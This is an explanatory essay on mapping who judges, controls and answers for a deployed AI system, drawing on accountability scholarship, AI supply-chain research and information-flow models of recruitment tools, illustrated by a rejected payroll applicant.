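# Mapping who decides, who controls and who must answer for a deployed AI system

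## What does it mean to answer for an AI system?

A deployed AI system involves the company that trained the underlying model, the company that turned the model into a product, the organisation that uses the product, the staff who supervise it from day to day, and the people its outputs affect. Mapping these relationships means writing down who makes which decisions, who can change or stop them, who carries the risk when they go wrong, and who has to account for the result. Lawyers, philosophers, political scientists and safety engineers have all worked out methods for parts of this task, but they often give the same words different meanings, so the concepts need to be defined first.

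Suppose a woman applies to a logistics firm for a job as a payroll clerk. The firm screens applications with a tool it bought, which scores each one out of 100, and rejects everyone below 60. She scores 54. She had spent two of the last five years caring for her father, and the tool marks down gaps in employment, which took nine points off her score. When she asks why the firm rejected her, the recruiter who approved that morning's list replies that the tool produced the score. The company that sells the tool says its customers choose the cut-off and make the hiring decisions. The tool runs on a language model from a third company, whose terms of use leave all employment decisions to the user. They may all be telling the truth, but she still does not know why the tool gave her a low score.

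In standard terms, the *developer* trained the model, the *provider* sells the tool under its own name, the *deployer* (the logistics firm) uses it in its own work, and the *operator* (the recruiter) runs it day to day.

### Actor and forum

Much current writing on AI accountability borrows a definition from the study of government. The public-administration scholar Bovens developed it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) to establish whether European Union officials answer to anyone. He defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and reach a verdict, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a person, such as a manager or journalist, or a body, such as a court, parliament or audit office. *Answerability* here means this whole relation, though some authors use the word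 more narrowly. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, for example, uses it only for the duty to give reasons.

Scholars disagree about whether consequences belong in the definition. Bovens thinks they do, because the possibility of a sanction separates answering from handing out information at will. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman in many countries cannot punish anyone but often secures redress, sometimes through a parliament that takes up the findings and presses a minister. Transparency alone is not enough under his definition. A provider that publishes a description of its scoring tool has informed the public, but no particular body has to read it, question it or act on it.

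*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for applications of large language models, divides the accountability relation into five elements: an actor, a forum, standards for judging the conduct, a process for demanding an explanation, and implications that follow from it. All five have to be present. The recruiter's reply falls short on four, so it does not count as answering in this sense. The firm is the actor, and someone is asking, but nothing in the case gives her a right to ask. No standard settles which reasons for rejecting a payroll clerk are good enough, the process consists of one email, and nothing happens to the firm if the email is useless.

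*Accountability in Artificial Intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) also defines accountability as answerability, and sets three conditions for it. Someone must have recognised authority to demand an account, that person or body must be able to interrogate the actor, and the actor's power must be limited, since an actor free to do as it pleases owes nobody a reason. The applicant has trouble with all three. The developer does not regard her as someone to whom it owes anything, the provider takes questions only from customers, and the firm may hire whom it likes except where the law or its own policy restrains it. Her moral claim is stronger than her practical position. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) argues that suffering harm through someone's blameworthy action is almost always enough to earn a place in the forum.

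Many of these relations begin when one party hands decision-making power to another. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) adopts the political scientist Lindberg's idea that whoever transferred the power may demand a justification and, if necessary, take the power back. The logistics firm has that relation to the provider, because it can cancel the contract. The applicant transferred no power, but Bovens's definition still covers her, just as it covers a court, which never delegated anything to the people who appear before it. A map that traced only delegation would therefore miss the forums that outsiders depend on.

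A forum may also be able to question only some of the parties involved. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) considers a public body whose software puts its designer's goals first. If citizens can question the public body but have no claim on the designer, answerability exists in form only. The same would be true for the applicant if the law required only the firm to answer her, because nobody at the firm knows why the tool marks down gaps.

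Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the definition with the AI itself as the actor, and complains that in too many cases people cannot question it, enter into a discussion with it or sanction it. A chatbot can at least produce replies to questions, but sanctioning one is harder. An engineering manager quoted in *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) could not imagine how a sanction would work: "we cannot put an algorithm to jail." Cooper and colleagues object to the phrase "accountable algorithms" because, they argue, it moves responsibility from developers, owners and operators to their product. Their objection seems right for any purpose that involves redress. A map can show the tool as producing outputs, but the lines of answerability have to end at people and organisations.

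### Four senses of "responsible"

"Responsible" has at least four meanings, so asking who is responsible for the rejection is not always the same as asking who must answer for it. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), from a group at the University of York, separates these meanings with a distinction that goes back to the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. The paper sets out what must hold for the sentence "actor A is responsible for occurrence O" to be true or fair in each sense, and provides a notation for diagramming it. It divides moral responsibility into being the author of an outcome (attributability) and deserving blame for it (accountability, in a narrower sense than Bovens's).

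| Sense | What has to hold | What it is necessary for |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | A was one of the causes of O | Legal liability; moral attributability |
| Role | A's position carries a task, a moral duty or a legal duty | Legal duty: liability. Moral duty or general moral standard: moral accountability |
| Legal liability | For most crimes, prohibited conduct with intention, recklessness or knowledge. For negligence, a duty of care, a breach, and harm that the breach caused and that falls within the duty | |
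| Moral attributability | A was a cause of O, could have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the result | Moral accountability |
| Moral accountability | O is attributable to A, and A fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care | |

Porter and colleagues set a low bar for causation: something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. The nine-point deduction, the cut-off of 60, the gap in the applicant's record and the recruiter's approval, along with the rest of the application, sufficed for the rejection. If any one of those four had been missing, the remaining conditions would not have sufficed. In this thin sense, the provider, the firm and the recruiter all caused the rejection, and so did the applicant's two years of care. Being a cause does not imply fault. A causal link is necessary for liability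 and for moral responsibility, but not sufficient for either.

The York group say a role-responsibility is well assigned when it describes the task clearly, suits the context, is achievable with the support available and does not clash with the actor's other duties. If the firm tells the recruiter to check every rejection and sends him 400 of them in a four-hour morning, he has 36 seconds for each. The task is still his, but the firm should not have assigned it in that form, and his failure to catch an unfair score is poor evidence of carelessness.

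"Who is responsible?" therefore has several correct answers in the applicant's case. The tool is responsible as a cause. It can also be responsible for a task, but it cannot be legally liable or morally responsible, because it is neither a legal person nor a voluntary actor. The recruiter is responsible for reviewing the list, since that is his job. The firm may be liable if it breached a legal duty towards applicants. Moral responsibility depends on facts not yet given. If the provider's product team knew that marking down gaps would count against people who care for relatives, and shipped the tool anyway, the team meets the conditions of choice and foresight. The recruiter, who did not know that gaps counted at all, probably does not. Someone who says "the recruiter is responsible" and someone who says "the provider is responsible" can both be right, and may disagree only about what the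 word means.

Vicarious liability, which Porter and colleagues mention but leave out of their diagrams, does not fit neatly into the table's order. It makes an employer pay for a wrong that an employee committed, and it would be a stretch to say that the employer must first have caused the harm. Strict liability also loosens the link between liability and fault. Cooper and colleagues favour it for a range of harms that many contributors produce, because it moves the cost from victims to whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. They add that the liable party, who compensates, need not be the accountable party, who answers. An institution can also designate someone to answer who did nothing wrong, because of that person's rank or ability to explain, and it can assign this role before anything has happened.

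### Judgment and authority

Two more terms describe what happens before there is anything to answer for. *Judgment* is weighing reasons to settle a case, including choosing the criteria for settling cases. *Authority* is the recognised right to make, approve, change or stop a decision. In a small firm that hires without software, one manager reads the application letters, decides what matters and makes the offer. The same person exercises both judgment and authority, so there is little need to distinguish them.

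With the screening tool, judgment and authority lay with different people. The provider's product team judged that a gap in employment counts against a candidate, but it had no authority to reject anyone. The firm's personnel manager judged that 60 was the right cutoff. The recruiter had the authority to approve or refuse each rejection, but he weighed nothing in the 36 seconds he took.

*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) lists several ways in which this separation goes wrong. A recommendation can take effect by default, an approver may lack the capacity to question it, or the file may show who signed but not the grounds they accepted. Heavy documentation can make matters worse by hiding where authority lies. Four different people may commission a system, maintain its evidence, approve its use and act on its output, and each should answer in proportion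 to their influence and control. The paper does not require an executive to reconstruct every operation of a model, which would be neither feasible nor very informative.

A person can also be responsible without having authority. Nguyen and colleagues call this *nominal responsibility*, where the person has a formal duty but cannot intervene. Their evidence is thin, consisting of three passages in the literature they coded and three in their 27 interviews with AI professionals. However, they present such counts as a measure of grounding, not of how common the condition is. The recruiter would be nominally responsible if the firm named him as its "responsible person" for the tool but only the provider could alter the deduction for gaps. He could apologise to the applicant but could not change how the tool treats the next one.

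### Many hands, barriers and gaps

When a group causes harm, looking for one person to blame may miss the cause and land on a convenient individual. *A Tech Blame Game*, an essay from the New England Board of Higher Education (NEBHE), credits the political scientist Dennis Thompson with naming this "the problem of many hands". In computing, this problem arises at several levels. A company produces software without one person in charge of every development decision, separate teams write separate modules, the modules rely on other firms' programs, and hardware may contribute to the fault. Machine learning adds the people who frame the task, choose the data, select the model and monitor it after release. The most visible cause of a harm, such as the recruiter's click, is therefore often far from the decision that mattered.

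Many hands is also the first of four barriers to accountability that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996. The others are treating bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and ownership without liability, where companies claim strong property rights in software but disclaim responsibility for the harm it does. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revised the list in 2022 and found that every barrier had grown. Developers now build on pre-trained models that many other people helped make. Statistical error looks like a property of the method, so the makers of a skin-cancer detector with 94% accuracy can dismiss each wrong diagnosis as part of the expected 6%, even though people decided to accept that margin. Companies blame the user as well as the computer, and they cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out. Cooper and colleagues are still fairly hopeful,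 because researchers chose to treat unfair discrimination by algorithms as something to correct rather than as another unavoidable bug.

Nguyen and colleagues think the talk of barriers is too optimistic. From 15 papers and their interviews, they derive 20 conditions under which, they argue, nobody can achieve accountability "regardless of effort". One is that software cannot suffer a penalty. The disagreement is narrower than the quoted phrase suggests, because they mean effort within an existing arrangement and accept that changing the arrangement may make accountability possible. It will never make sense to punish software, but whether a provider has to explain its scoring rule to a rejected applicant depends on contracts and laws, which people can rewrite.

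A *responsibility gap* is a harm for which no one seems to meet the conditions of responsibility. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004, using the example of machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. Moral responsibility requires control and foresight, and if a machine rewrites its own rules in use, its makers and users may have neither. The applicant's case would raise this problem if nobody had chosen to mark down gaps and the tool had learned the pattern by itself from the firm's past hires. A researcher interviewed by Nguyen and colleagues asked whether a developer who set only the initial parameters still answers for a model that has been learning in production for six months. A responsibility gap leaves no candidates for blame, unlike the problem of many hands, where there are too many. Philosophers dispute whether such gaps exist and how much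 they matter. Even if they do exist, they are gaps in blame, and perhaps in liability, so the firm can still name someone who must explain the tool's behaviour and put it right.

### What a map has to record

For each decision, a usable map has to separate who judges, who has authority, who bears the risk, and who answers to whom. Bearing the risk means suffering the loss if the decision is wrong, whoever is at fault. Chaturvedi and colleagues would attach to each actor the record it can use to answer, such as the provider's design rationale, the deployer's audit trail, or the operator's review notes. The map below covers the applicant's case, with plausible guesses where the story gives no details.

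| Decision | Who judges | Who has authority | Who bears the risk | Who answers, and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark down gaps in employment | Provider's product team | Provider | Applicants with gaps; the firm, if it loses good clerks | Provider to the firm, under their contract |
| Set the cut-off at 60 | Firm's personnel manager | Personnel manager | Applicants just below the line | Personnel manager to the firm's directors |
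| Reject this applicant | Nobody on the day; the two earlier choices settled it | Recruiter | The applicant | Recruiter to the personnel manager |

The last column holds three working lines of answerability. None of them runs to the applicant, who bears the risk in every row.

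## Which organisations stand behind one deployed system?

The developer, the provider and the logistics firm have appeared in the applicant's case so far, but a longer search would turn up other organisations. The developer probably bought labelled training data from a contractor, and it may rent its computers from a cloud company that also serves the provider. Together these organisations form an *AI supply chain*, the organisations whose data, models, software and services make up one deployed system. Mapping the chain has to come before dividing up responsibility, because nobody can assign a duty to an organisation they have not identified.

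### Drawing the chain

A mapper can start at the deployed system and work upstream to the supplier of each component, then to that supplier's own suppliers, and downstream to those who receive the output and those affected by it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four positions along this chain, namely the developer; the deployer, which is one or more companies that adapt the model; the user, which is the organisation that puts it to work; and the recipient, who experiences the result without having had any part in producing it. In the payroll case, the deployer is the provider and the user is the logistics firm.

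The mapper then draws separate lines for data, model access, contracts and payments, because these do not always link the same parties. The woman's application goes from her to the firm, then to the provider, then to the developer's model on the cloud company's machines, and a score comes back. Contracts and payments link only the firm with the provider, the provider with the developer, and the developer with its own suppliers. The data line starts and ends with her, but she has no contract with anyone and pays nobody, so she cannot sue for breach or take her business elsewhere.

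Finally, the mapper notes what each actor can see and what it can change. The entries below are again plausible guesses.

| Actor | Contributes | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data contractor and its labellers | Labelled training examples | The examples and the labelling instructions | The labels, within those instructions |
| Cloud host | Computers that run the model | Who pays, and how much traffic they send | Prices, capacity, whether to serve a customer |
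| Developer | The language model | How it trained the model; requests from the provider | The model, its standing instructions, the terms of use |
| Provider | The scoring tool | Its own scoring rules and the scores | The deduction for gaps; the choice of model |
| Logistics firm | Applications and the cut-off | Applications, scores and later hires | The cut-off; whether to keep the tool |
| Applicant | Her application | The rejection | What she writes in her next application |

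### The accountability horizon

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) explains why a real deployer would struggle to fill in the upper half of that table. Vendors used to combine other firms' components into a finished product, but companies now tend to rent components as online services. The supplier runs the component on its own machines and keeps control of it, while the customer sends in data and gets results back.

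Cobbe and colleagues identify four features of the resulting supply chains, which typically no one controls overall. Different organisations produce, deploy and use the system, and they depend on one another. The organisations and the data flows between them keep changing. The largest suppliers work across many markets and control several stages of production and distribution. More and more chains run through the same few suppliers.

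An organisation in such a chain may know little about others even one or two steps away. Cobbe and colleagues use the term *accountability horizon* for the point in a supply chain beyond which a given actor cannot see who else is involved or what they do. Each actor's horizon is different. The logistics firm knows the provider and may have read the developer's name in the small print, but it has never heard of the data contractor. The developer receives requests from the provider but may not know that they concern payroll clerks. Suppliers of AI services make few checks, if any, on who their customers are or what they intend to do.

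An organisation's limited view of its supply chain matters most when something goes wrong upstream. If a face-recognition service performs poorly on some groups of people, every application built on it inherits the fault. The companies that built those applications may notice only when their own product goes wrong, and may then be unable to tell where the fault lies. Testing each component separately is not enough to rule out faults in the whole system, because the testers may have assumed different threats and a guarantee that holds for one component can fail for the combination.

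Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, give three reasons why the organisation using a system may not know its risks. Suppliers keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from how two companies' products interact, and so appear only in use. Better disclosure would address only the first. An organisation with a complete list of suppliers therefore still needs to test the assembled system on the people it will affect.

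*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) finds few standards of practice and little robust record-keeping along AI supply chains, which makes it difficult to trace the point of failure or the party with the power to fix it. Each participant can plausibly blame another, and companies' reputations may suffer from faults that began elsewhere.

### Hidden instructions in layers

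A language model receives a *user prompt*, which is the user's current request, and a *system prompt*, which contains standing instructions that take precedence over it. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes how several organisations write standing instructions for the same model. The developer writes the base layer, companies that build on the model add their own layers after it, and the user's request comes last, but most of these parties see only the text they wrote themselves.

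Suppose the developer instructs its model to distrust dates it cannot verify, the provider adds an instruction to mark down gaps in employment, and the firm adds that it values long service. All three instructions count against a woman who spent two years at home with her father, but nobody has the full text needed to see their combined effect. Asking the model is not a reliable way to find out. For example, Microsoft suggests a system prompt for its Azure OpenAI Service that instructs the model to decline questions about its rules because they are "confidential and permanent".

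Neumann and colleagues also tested whether the layer in which a fact appears affects the output. They tested six commercial models with 50 descriptors of demographic groups, such as religions and disabilities. Each descriptor appeared in the system prompt in one condition, in the user prompt in another, and in neither in a third. The models described groups and made rankings in 40 scenarios about allocating resources. Placing the descriptor in the system prompt produced more biased descriptions in all six models, and the difference grew with model size. This placement could also move the rankings further from the baseline.

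These models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect may have changed. The finding still gives a mapper reason to record who wrote each layer as well as what it contains. Neumann and colleagues want audits to cover system prompts, which seems right, but they could write only the layer open to paying customers and, like other outsiders, had no access to the developers' own layer.

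### A map of the industry

Thousands of deployments share the same upstream suppliers, so mapping that part of the chain once would save work. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) have started to do this in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They began with 36 major suppliers of general-purpose models and searched Google for news of their partnerships, deals and investments, one month at a time from November 2022 to October 2026. Software downloaded the pages it could reach, and a language model read each one twice. For every pair of organisations it found, the model recorded the type of link (such as investment, supply or ownership), its direction, its status and the passage that supported it.

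The collection holds over 13,000 documents and covers about 9,700 organisations. After removing rarely mentioned organisations and unclear links, Cen and colleagues analysed 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links, counting each link at most once a month. They checked 50 randomly chosen records by hand. Forty-five were correct on all five points, one gave the wrong status, and four had sources that could no longer be checked. This is good accuracy for the recorded links, but the check does not measure how many links are missing. Private deals never reach the public documents, and about 80% of the monthly links come from a single document.

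Cen and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each company's share of the established links between companies and adds up the squares. If four companies have 25% each, the index is 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally connected companies that would produce the same score, which here is 4. If one company had 70% and the other three had 10% each, the index would be 0.52 and the equivalent number 1.9.

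| Part of the network | Companies | Share of links held by top 10% | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 80.0% | 51.0 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 85.5% | 18.4 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 27.6 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 38.2 |

Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most links overall, partly because of the search method. Every query named one of the 36 starting companies, so those companies were bound to appear often, and Cen and colleagues accept that this skews their rankings. The shares also count reported relationships, not money. Cen and colleagues think shares based on revenue would probably show more concentration, which is plausible for chips and cloud computing. They also say concentration has risen over time, but the evidence is mixed. One of the three measures they cite is the equivalent number of companies with equal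 shares, and a rise in that number suggests a more even spread.

Concentration matters to the logistics firm when it wants something changed. If the provider has 2,000 customers of similar size, losing this one would cost it 0.05% of its revenue, while the firm would have to rebuild its hiring process. Cobbe and colleagues describe this as an asymmetry of dependence that gives the supplier power over the customer. The provider may be in an equally weak position with the developer. Smaller customers get standard-form contracts, and a supplier can alter its terms or withdraw a service.

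Changing suppliers may achieve less than the firm expects. A rival screening tool could run on the same model, or on another model in the same company's data centres. In one representative chain drawn by Cobbe and colleagues, the same company supplies infrastructure for an AI service, sells an AI service to another cloud company, and hosts the finished application. A deployer that wants a real alternative has to trace each candidate at least two steps upstream before signing. If all of them depend on the same developer's model, the firm can only work around the model's faults or do without it, and the firm's map should show this. Otherwise a reader may mistake the firm's right to cancel one contract for control over the model.

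### How developers place responsibility elsewhere

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems in companies, universities and open-source projects. Most acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they tended to place the duty to prevent it elsewhere in the supply chain. Where they placed it depended on their own position in the chain.

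One interviewee near the top of the chain compared himself to someone who makes machines for making pipe. A customer had turned the pipe into gun barrels, and he did not see how he could have stopped that, "because I didn't make the gun." In the middle of the chain, an engineer who built translation demonstrations from existing components did not accept full responsibility for the underlying framework. He expected the next engineer to know about bias and held the client ultimately responsible. Further down the chain, a technical lead whose company made virtual-reality software for defence customers was glad that programme managers stood between him and the users, because this let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects" of the work.

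Widder and Nafus trace much of this to *modularity*, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that a programmer can work on one without knowing the details of the rest. Modularity is sensible for large systems, since nobody could work if they had to foresee every use of every component. But it also encourages people to treat those affected by a system as one more detail they don't need to know about. Growth has a similar effect. One interviewee knew all his clients and what they did, but expected to lose track once he had 10,000.

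The interviews also show what can reconnect people with how their work is used. Some interviewees worried about their reputations, and others had to explain their work to friends and relatives. One engineer inspected the footage for a project described as "object tracking" and saw garment workers whose workday ran from six in the morning to nine at night. The system would have recorded their breaks as inactivity. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client left. She might have built the system if she had seen only the specification. Another interviewee wanted to know where people used his software and for what purpose, which he could learn from a map of the chain.

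Widder and Nafus recruited partly through existing contacts, and 26 of their 27 interviewees were men. They carried out the interviews before ChatGPT made general-purpose models a routine component. A more recent framework by Nguyen and colleagues still includes accountability gaps between organisations, which they trace to supply chains, outsourcing and the relationships between providers, deployers and users. But they cite Widder and Nafus in support, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

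### People missing from the map

A map of organisations leaves out people by design. The network drawn by Cen and colleagues links Scale AI, which supplies labelled data, to Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta, but does not show the people who do the labelling. Cobbe and colleagues note that suppliers often outsource this work to low-paid and insecure workers in the Global South. Companies can use their distance from these workers as an excuse. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder recalls that OpenAI disavowed accountability for the pay and conditions of workers who filtered traumatic content for ChatGPT, on the grounds that a subcontractor had hired them. The payroll applicant is missing for a different reason. She is not a customer or user of any company in the chain, so a map of commercial links would never include her.

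Benjamin (2025), in *Centring the Margins*, reverses the order of work. The mapper puts the people most affected at the centre, with the most marginalised closest to the middle, and adds three layers around them:

- the technical objects, placed near the people they directly affect;
- the workers who build, run, regulate or resist the system, from data labellers to campaigners;
- the organisations and ideas that influence decisions about it.

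The map also has four sectors, which Benjamin takes from the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins. They distinguish power that works through social structure, institutions and their procedures, culture, and everyday encounters. Arrows show who affects whom rather than where data flows. Double lines mark strong influence, and dashed lines mark missing or broken links. The mapper also marks gaps in knowledge and points where someone could intervene.

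The mapper uses public material, such as company records, press reports, policy documents and answers to freedom-of-information requests, to avoid extracting more data from people the system has already collected data on. Benjamin recommends drawing the map with others and recording what the mapper could not find out.

Benjamin applies the method to three British systems. One is the algorithm that the exams regulator Ofqual used in 2020 to replace cancelled school exams. The algorithm ranked students by their teachers' assessments and gave each the grade that students of the same rank at that school had typically achieved in earlier years. The map shows that about 39% of students received lower grades than their teachers had assessed, and about 2% received higher ones. It also traces the protests, legal challenges and press coverage that led the government to withdraw the algorithm and give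 students the higher of the two grades.

Benjamin treats the unknowns as key components in the map of the Department for Work and Pensions' fraud checks on requests for benefit advances. A freedom-of-information response confirmed that bias was occurring, but officials had blacked out what the bias was and whom it affected. "Impacted groups" therefore sits near the centre of the map, marked unknown. The third map covers Police Scotland's possible use of live facial recognition. Benjamin draws the arrow from the cameras to the people they turn into potential suspects, whereas a data-flow diagram would show faces travelling from the public to a camera.

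For the payroll case, this method would put people who have left work to care for relatives at the centre, whereas the supply-chain table lists one applicant in its last row. It would add carers' organisations and the belief that an unbroken record signals reliability, which may be why the product team thought the deduction reasonable. Those additions help to explain the decision and show who might contest it. The method covers less about contracts and payments, which the firm needs to understand if it wants the deduction removed. Benjamin admits that a map can have more holes than points, or so many points that nobody can read it, and that another mapper would give a different account. The three maps illustrate the method but don't test whether it leads to better decisions. It seems best to use both kinds of map, starting with Benjamin's, because it identifies the people whose treatment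 the supply-chain table has to explain.

### When the map goes out of date

A map of a supply chain shows it at a particular moment. Some chains vary from one use to the next. Cobbe and colleagues describe a video service that calls a second company's face-recognition system only when it detects a face, so the full list of participants is known only afterwards. Links between regular partners last longer, but their terms change. In 2023 Cobbe and colleagues reported that customers could reach OpenAI's commercial services only through Microsoft's cloud. Cen and colleagues quote an April 2026 article that calls the companies' partnership "transactional, not exclusive".

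An automatically updated map has this problem too. Cen and colleagues record the status of each link as of the date of the document that reported it, so one extract from their network shows Microsoft with exclusive access to OpenAI's technology and also shows OpenAI distributing its models through Google Cloud. Each statement may have been true when it was published. Every link on a map needs a date, and someone has to recheck the old links.

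A model update is harder to spot, because every organisation and link can stay the same. Suppose the developer replaces its model with a new version under the same name. The provider and the firm change nothing, yet an application that scored 54 in March scores 61 in April. The map still lists the right companies, but the firm tested a model that is no longer in use.

Contracts can deal with part of this. The firm could ask the provider for:

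- notice, say 30 days ahead, of any change to the model, the standing instructions or the scoring rules;
- the right to stay on the old version while it tests the new one;
- a current list of the suppliers behind the tool, with notice when one joins or leaves;
- a record of the model version and instructions behind each score;
- a promise to obtain matching terms from the developer.

The last of these matters most, because the provider cannot give notice of a change it has not been told about. It is also the hardest to get, since a small provider will probably have to accept the developer's standard contract, just as the firm may have to accept the provider's.

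A deployer without those terms can still watch for changes itself. The firm could keep 100 old applications and resubmit them on the first of each month. Language models can give slightly different answers to the same input, so the firm should first run each application several times to learn how much its scores normally vary. If the scores later move outside that range, something upstream has changed, and the firm can stop relying on the tool until the provider identifies the change.

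## Where is the decision made?

The provider's choice to deduct points for gaps and the logistics firm's choice of cut-off had settled the payroll applicant's case before the recruiter approved the list. Without the deduction she would have scored 63 and passed. The firm's policy may well say that the recruiter decides which applicants to reject, and his approval is on every list, but he could have saved her application only by departing from the list.

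A supply-chain map identifies the organisations behind those choices, but it does not show how an application turns into a rejection. *Information flow modelling* shows this by recording what information goes into each step of a process, who or what performs the step, and what comes out. In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) apply the method to a recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. They argue that a reader can find out who really makes a decision by tracing the paths that lead to its outcome, regardless of what is written in the policy or what anyone intended.

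### Sites and channels

The models consist of *sites* and *channels*. Sites hold information, such as a CV, a score or a shortlist. Channels are steps that turn the information at some sites into new information at others, such as scoring, an interview or a meeting. People perform some channels and software performs others, but the diagram represents both in the same way. In the payroll case, one channel turns the application and the provider's scoring rules into a score. Another turns the score and the cut-off into a list of rejections. A third, the recruiter's approval, turns the list into emails.

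Formally, an information network is a triple N = ⟨S, C, ≥⟩. S is a finite set of sites, and C is a finite set of channels, each connecting at least one input site to at least one output site. The ordering ≥ puts every channel's inputs before its outputs, so information only moves forwards.

A mapper can always add detail, which Brännström and colleagues call *refinement*. For example, the mapper can split a site into parts, insert a step inside a channel, or show that only part of an input affects the output. In the simplest model, the municipality's tool takes in candidates and an interview template and produces a ranked list with scores. One refinement of that model shows how the tool produces the list. The tool filters the candidates, interviews them and then evaluates their answers. L(N) is the set of all networks that refine N, including N itself.

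Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2025), in *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow*, describe how to build such a model in five steps:

1. Interview the people who do the work, while two interviewers independently sketch the flow of information.
2. Combine the sketches and check that every channel has the inputs it needs.
3. Label each channel by type, such as filtering or ranking, and by who performs it.
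4. Go through the channels again and mark where bias could enter and what safeguards exist.
5. Trace the paths from those points to the people affected.

No interviewee has to understand the whole process. If a recruiter and a developer describe the same step differently, the mapper learns something about how well the recruiter understands the tool. The resulting map shows only where bias could enter and whom it could affect, and finding out whether it does takes data from real cases.

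### Eight steps without the tool

The municipality commissioned an assessment of the tool before using it. The researchers interviewed recruiters, hiring managers, technical staff and representatives of the provider one to one for more than ten hours. They also read the municipality's policies and the provider's compliance documents, and checked their models with the people involved. Brännström co-owns the auditing firm that carried out the assessment, so he has a commercial interest in the method, though the municipality's fee is no reason to doubt the diagrams if it followed the usual pattern.

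The auditing firm received payment for the assessment but not for the academic analysis.

The municipality fills everything from senior management posts to large numbers of temporary jobs, and its process varies. The version in the model is for senior posts. Staff first write a *requirement profile*, which lists the competencies and other criteria for the job. The process then has eight steps:

1. The candidate submits a CV.
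2. A recruiter scores the candidate against the profile on a four-grade scale.
3. The hiring manager does the same, independently.
4. The recruiter and the hiring manager meet and agree on a shortlist.
5. An outside company gives the shortlisted candidates a personality test.
6. The candidates sit an interview about the competencies in the profile.
7. The recruiter checks references and credentials.
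8. The hiring manager makes the final choice, on the recruiter's recommendation.

People exercise judgment at several of these points, but they leave few records of it. The initial scoring requires no structured documentation. Participants in the selection meeting draw on the scores and their broader impressions of the candidates, and nobody formally records the reasons for the shortlist.

### Ten steps inside the tool

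The tool interviews candidates by chat and ranks them. Step 1 removes candidates who fail a mandatory requirement. In steps 2 to 4, the remaining candidates answer simple questions, free-text questions and questions about their competence. Steps 5 to 7 score the three kinds of answer automatically, using fixed rules and language models. Alternatively, a human evaluator can assess the candidate in step 8. Step 9 combines the results into a *scored template*, which shows a score for each question, and step 10 ranks the candidates.

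With this model, Brännström and colleagues can say exactly when a system answers a question. They treat a question as a set of alternative networks N₁, …, Nₖ, one for each possible answer. The alternatives share some structure, which the question takes for granted. If P is the model of the tool, there are three possibilities:

- P settles the question *fully* if it falls within L(Nᵢ) for exactly one alternative. P is then a more detailed version of that answer and of no other.
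- P settles the question *partly* if it rules out at least one alternative but leaves several open.
- P does not settle the question *at all* if it rules out nothing, or if it lacks the structure that the question takes for granted.

The model is enough to determine whether the CV is used in scoring, because that depends only on whether a path leads from the CV to the scored template. A reader who traces back from the scored template reaches the scores for the answers, then the answers and the questions that prompted them, but never the CV, so the CV is not used. The developers say they left CVs out by design.

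That answer holds only for the tool. In the municipality's own process, the recruiter and the hiring manager both score candidates from their CVs. The model can't be used to tell a candidate which line of her CV lowered her score in the tool, because there is no path from her CV to that score.

The model only partly settles whether scoring is automatic. It contains four ways of getting from answers to scores: rules, free-text analysis, automated competence assessment and manual assessment. It rules out any other way but does not specify which of the four is used. To find out what happened to a particular candidate, someone needs a *trace*, a record of one run with the actual information at every site.

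Sometimes the model doesn't show how a decision is made. When the researchers asked how the free-text scoring works, they found no further steps inside that channel. The mapper may have missed some, or the channel may be a language model that nobody can describe in much more detail.

### One score, two meanings

The tool scores most candidates automatically, and a minority go to outsourced human evaluators instead. The system documentation describes how the tool selects that minority, but the output did not identify those candidates, so a recruiter could not tell whether the tool or a human evaluator had produced a score.

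The two routes use different standards. Human evaluators take earlier answers into account when they score later ones, whereas the software scores each answer independently. Suppose a candidate describes a budget dispute in her third answer and writes "as in the case above" in her seventh. A human evaluator may give her credit for the earlier example, but the software scores the seventh answer without it. If two candidates each receive 70 points by different routes, a recruiter would be wrong to treat their scores as equivalent, and nothing on the screen would reveal the mistake.

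The undisclosed route also limits what the recruiter can infer about everyone else. If she knows of six automatic routes to a score but nobody has told her about a seventh, she cannot say that any of the six produced a particular score, because the seventh might have. Brännström and colleagues therefore exclude the known routes as explanations when they work out what someone in her position can answer. This rule is strict, but it prevents a partial description from being treated as a full one.

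### Who needs to ask what

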